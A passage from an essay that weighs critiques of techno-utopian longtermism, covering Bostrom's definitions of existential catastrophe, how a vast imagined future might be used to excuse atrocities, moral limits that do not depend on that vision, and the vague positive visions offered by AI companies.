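- total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, so that extra happy people make the world better whenever they live
- strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the very long run

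Someone who holds all three will think that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value. She will regard failing to reach it as an existential catastrophe and preventing that failure as an overwhelming duty. Cremer and Kemp call this a simplified type, since many writers accept only parts of it, but they say Karnofsky's work strongly echoes it.

The critics' charge holds for Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation. A society falls into this category if it survives but never reaches technological maturity, however good life there may be. Cremer and Kemp imagine people who live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's classification, this is an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that kills everyone. Although the category looks neutral because its definition mentions no values,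 calling those billion years a catastrophe makes sense only if a more advanced future would be vastly better.

They overstate their case in other places. They say that Bostrom equates desirable futures with technological maturity, but he considers maturity necessary for success, not sufficient, and would count a mature civilisation of unconscious machines as a failure. They also say that he treats the peaceful billion years and the nuclear war as morally equivalent, but two outcomes can both be catastrophes without being equally bad.

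Maxipok treats extinction and peaceful stagnation alike. Suppose one policy carries a 10% risk of extinction, another carries an 11% risk of peaceful stagnation, and both otherwise lead to a splendid future. Under maxipok we should choose the first. But if the splendid future is worth 100 and extinction 0, the second is better whenever peaceful stagnation is worth more than about 9. Many people would value a billion years of fair and sustainable life far above that.

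Cremer and Kemp add that this way of thinking forces people either to develop technologies so dangerous that only mass surveillance can control them, or to stop and suffer another kind of existential catastrophe. But Bostrom counts stopping as a catastrophe only if a society never reaches maturity, so the world could ban a particular weapon, or pause for a century, without causing one. Cremer and Kemp themselves mention a successful ban, the 1976 convention against using the weather as a weapon.

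Later definitions of existential catastrophe do not mention technological maturity. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord define it as the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Cremer and Kemp think people still picture a technologically mature future when they apply these definitions. Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, and they object that he does not explain why farming, cities or states would bring humanity closer to its potential. He could answer that foraging could never support nearly as many people, and that foragers could never deflect an asteroid. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on valuing large numbers of people or very long survival, which not everyone does.

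In one respect they prefer Bostrom's version, because he states his commitments openly and readers can reject them. "Potential" is easier to accept, but each reader may take it to mean whatever she values. For example, Bostrom wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". A Catholic bishop might think that ruling it out would save humanity. Both could support protecting humanity's potential while disagreeing about whether to allow that transformation.

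Ord would leave such disputes to the long reflection, once the world is safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't know when our potential is safe if we don't know what it is. This is a good objection when applied to genetic enhancement but not to asteroids, and Cremer and Kemp accept that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction. They propose studying two questions separately: how likely extinction is, and which societies would be good. For the second, they suggest starting with dystopias that most moral views reject.

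Cremer and Kemp offer only weak evidence that few people share the techno-utopian picture. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, from 2007, 90% of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association were men. Neither survey measured public opinion, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas. When Schubert and colleagues told people the future would be very good, most found extinction uniquely bad, but the text did not mention posthumans. The public may well share the general hope but reject some philosophers' specific versions of it.

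Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" has also drawn criticism. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of Schuster and Woods's book *Calamity Theory* (2021), endorses the theorist Claire Colebrook's complaint that Bostrom makes intelligence the measure for comparing all lives. Bostrom's verdict on the unconscious machines, however intelligent, counts against that complaint too. But the phrase does leave out every other species.

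### What an immense good might excuse

Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives on Earth has a consequence that alarms his critics. As Umbau's *Philosophy Against the Present* recounts, he infers that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The sum is

10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>,

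or a hundred million lives. Suppose a government claims that killing a million of its opponents will reduce existential risk by that much. Anyone who only counts expected lives would have to approve if she believed the claim. Nobody could check it, because we have no way to measure a change of one in a hundred million in the chance of something that has never happened.

Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist and now a prominent critic, presses this point in Salon. Torres asks "what exactly is off the table" if the end justifies the means and the end is a world of astronomical value. Torres thinks this kind of reasoning lay behind some of history's worst atrocities and already affects the AI industry. Torres cites workers in poor countries who earned as little as $1.32 an hour sifting through horrifying material to help build AI systems. These wages are weak evidence that utopian visions are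 to blame, since clothing companies also pay very low wages without promising a utopia. Torres quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, on the abundance to come, but does not show that the company used this promise to justify the wages.

Large numbers can also mislead people who intend no harm. Umbau cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's conclusion that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country. He reasoned that people in rich countries are more innovative and productive, and so do more for later generations. A donor who agreed might still give to poor countries, where saving a life costs far less. But many people would think the reasoning has gone wrong if it makes a child's life matter less because of where she was born.

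Vagueness makes abuse easier, because whoever holds power can fill in the details. People can see whether a ruler has delivered the bread he promised, but if he promises a glorious civilisation in a thousand years, he can describe almost any policy as a step towards it. Umbau adds that transhumanists regard improving human beings as a process without end, so it is unclear when humanity would have fulfilled its potential and could stop making sacrifices for it. This objection does not apply to Karnofsky's steps, which people are supposed to welcome for their own sake.

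Cremer and Kemp expect the abuse to come through emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the threat of nuclear war led it to let the president alone order a nuclear launch. They also cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disasters' severity. They fear that Bostrom's work on dangerous technologies could encourage the use of such powers. He has considered a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, monitored by officers who can send in the police.

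But the American officials in these examples acted because they feared attacks on people alive at the time, not because they hoped to reach utopia. This supports Karnofsky's reply that people also use present-day goals to excuse bad means. He rejects such reasoning whether the goal is utopian or present-day.

His reply shows that people can find bad excuses without a vision of the future, but such a vision may still excuse especially great harms. A terrorist attack might kill thousands of people, so even someone who only counts lives would refuse to kill a million to prevent it. When 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, counting lives would rule out very few ways of protecting them.

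### Limits that do not depend on the vision

People can protect themselves against this reasoning by accepting moral limits that hold however good the future might be. Someone who will not torture prisoners or kill political opponents for any goal can refuse without estimating the value of the year 3000, and can still care about the long-term future as much as they like.

These limits have to be strict. Many people think that a rule against killing the innocent may be broken to save enough lives, perhaps a million. But a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10<sup>16</sup> future lives is worth ten million lives in expectation, which would satisfy the exception. Someone who wants to keep the exception for real emergencies should therefore not count speculative future lives towards it.

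The goal can also include a limit on how it is reached. MacAskill defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so someone can hold that if a dictator seizes power and then rules kindly, the result cannot be a near-best future because of how it came about. This limit is sensible but not enough by itself, because the dictator could accept that his future falls short of the best and still argue that it is much better than extinction.

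Another approach gives up the promise of utopia but keeps the duty to survive. Schuster and Woods recommend the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas. In a book published in German in 1979, Jonas argued that because modern technology lets us destroy the conditions of human life, we have a new duty to make sure there will always be people capable of taking responsibility. In his view, we have no duty to achieve perfection or end all suffering. Schuster and Woods read him as also forbidding us to make permanent decisions about the human condition on behalf of later generations.

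On Jonas's view, a person can fully oppose extinction without any vision of what comes afterwards, so nobody can use the promise of paradise to justify crimes to her. But this view gives her no reason to prefer a glorious future to a merely decent one, so she has to give up part of Karnofsky's argument. A government could also abuse the duty to survive by claiming that survival requires emergency powers, so the strict limits are necessary here too.

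Cremer and Kemp would rather rely on democracy, with assemblies of ordinary citizens discussing policies on existential risk and a wider public approving them. They think citizens would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a techno-utopia. They are probably right, since voters could be among those sacrificed. But foreigners, animals and future generations have no vote. Voters may also refuse to pay for good safety measures, as the low rank Americans gave extinction in Coleman and colleagues' survey suggests. Public approval is a useful check on cruel policies, but it does not guarantee enough concern for the future.

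### A promised heaven

In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, Woods calls the hope of separating intelligence from the body "a deeply Christian dream" and links it to the idea of an immortal soul. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* describes a "new-age religion" among powerful people in Silicon Valley who regard humanity as a transitional species.

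Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* is easy to compare to preaching, because preachers have said similar things for centuries. Bostrom writes as a higher being who greets the reader as close kin and hopes she will become like him, "like the flower that follows the seed". Umbau quotes the letter's warning that "your body is a deathtrap".

In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász argue that transhumanism is a religion in the sense of the psychologist William James. On their reading of James, a religion is a set of experiences that shape a person's identity, which can include peak experiences and a feeling of transcendence. Mystical experiences are also brief and hard to put into words. Bostrom's letter fits this description well, but falling in love can fit it too, so calling the letter's hope religious in this sense does not show whether it is reasonable.

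Carlsmith answers the taunt "rapture of the nerds", which compares hopes like Bostrom's to the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. He agrees that people can relate to utopia in a religious way, and he thinks hope, wonder and humility are appropriate attitudes towards it. But he says a utopia, if anyone built one, would be a physical place where people still had to share resources and settle disputes, and where some things were beyond their power. He adds that nobody is promising it would be perfect or last for ever.

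If utopia is meant as a physical possibility, evidence can count against it. Suppose people's lives stopped getting better once they had escaped poverty and disease. Suppose also that scientists found a safe way to give people peak experiences every day, but those who tried it soon thought their lives no better than before. Believers in a glorious future should then become less confident. Karnofsky, who calls his conviction a kind of faith in the unseen, does not say what would change his mind. The comparison with faith is fair if a vision is so vague that its supporters could reconcile it with any evidence.

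Schuster and Woods also complain that people who study existential risk seem to ignore that extinction is inevitable because every star will eventually burn out. This is unfair to Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk covers only premature extinction, whereas someone promised eternal life would object to extinction at any time.

They have a better objection to what the vision contains. They think people care for one another partly because everyone is vulnerable, and they quote Jonas's remark that "Only for the changeable and the perishable can one be responsible". This objection applies to the blissful inhabitants of Bostrom's letter, who have little need of anyone's care. It applies much less to Karnofsky's in-between worlds, where people fail at what they love. Even people who lived for 500 years would still change and could still die.

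### When more detail would help

Some of these objections concern the vision's vagueness and others its content. The table shows how a fuller description of the future from the vision's supporters would affect each one.

| Objection | Aimed at | Effect of more detail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell which losses count as catastrophic | Vagueness | Largely answers it |
| Rulers can claim that any policy serves the goal | Vagueness | Lets people check some claims, but gives rulers a plan to impose |
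| Some people may have no place in the future | Both | Shows them whether they do, and may confirm their fears |
| A good life without advanced technology counts as failure | Content | Makes the judgement easier to see, but does not justify it |
| The good is so large that it outweighs any cost | Content | Does nothing |
| The hope resembles a promised heaven | Both | Makes the future more worldly, but also easier to dislike |

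Disability shows how adding detail to a vision can reassure people or alarm them. Torres says we should always ask who a utopia is for. The futures consultant Monika Bielskyte, whom Torres interviews in Salon, says that marginalised people hardly ever appear in utopias, and that the presence of disabled people even seems to contradict the idea of one. A deaf woman cannot tell from a vague promise that everyone will flourish whether she should worry. Adding that every school will teach sign language may reassure her. But if the vision also says that nobody will be born deaf, she may conclude that its supporters want a world without people like her, though some deaf people would welcome that change. Bielskyte proposes designing the future with the people it affects instead of for them.

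Carlsmith gives a reason to stop well short of a complete plan. He thinks the most dangerous fervour comes when people believe their own movement is finally building paradise, and he quotes the novelist Milan Kundera's remark that the rulers of paradise then have to build a small gulag beside it. It is harder for people to believe they are building paradise when nobody has designed it yet.

### What AI companies leave out

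Most of this vagueness concerns people who will live long after us and can settle the details themselves. MacAskill points to a case with much less time, the race among several of the world's biggest companies to build superintelligence. Their leaders have named benefits such as cures for diseases, better mental health, abundance and excellent education, but he calls this "a far cry from a complete positive vision" because superintelligence would transform society, not just make it richer and healthier. He told 80,000 Hours that we are careening towards a vision that is "just a void".

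The list is easy to agree with, much as Karnofsky's respondents agreed that nobody should go hungry, but it is compatible with very different societies, including a dictatorship that has cured cancer. It does not specify who could change the aims of the AI systems, how people would earn a living if machines did their jobs better, or whether the AI systems would have rights. MacAskill expects markets and competition between countries to settle these questions if nobody answers them beforehand, and he sees little reason to think the result would be nearly as good as it could be.

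The companies could answer much of this complaint without predicting how people will live in a century. For example, they could say which institutions would be able to overrule them and what they would refuse to do even if a government asked.

MacAskill mentions a few writers who have gone further, including the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that AI could make everyone so much richer that most people should care more about achieving that abundance than about the size of their share. If the economy grew a thousandfold, someone whose share fell from 10% to 1% would still have a hundred times as much as before. This is a good argument about food, housing and medicine, but it does not apply to political power, because the total amount of power does not grow. A group whose share of power fell from 10% to 1% would lose most of its influence, and might then be unable to defend its share of the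 wealth.
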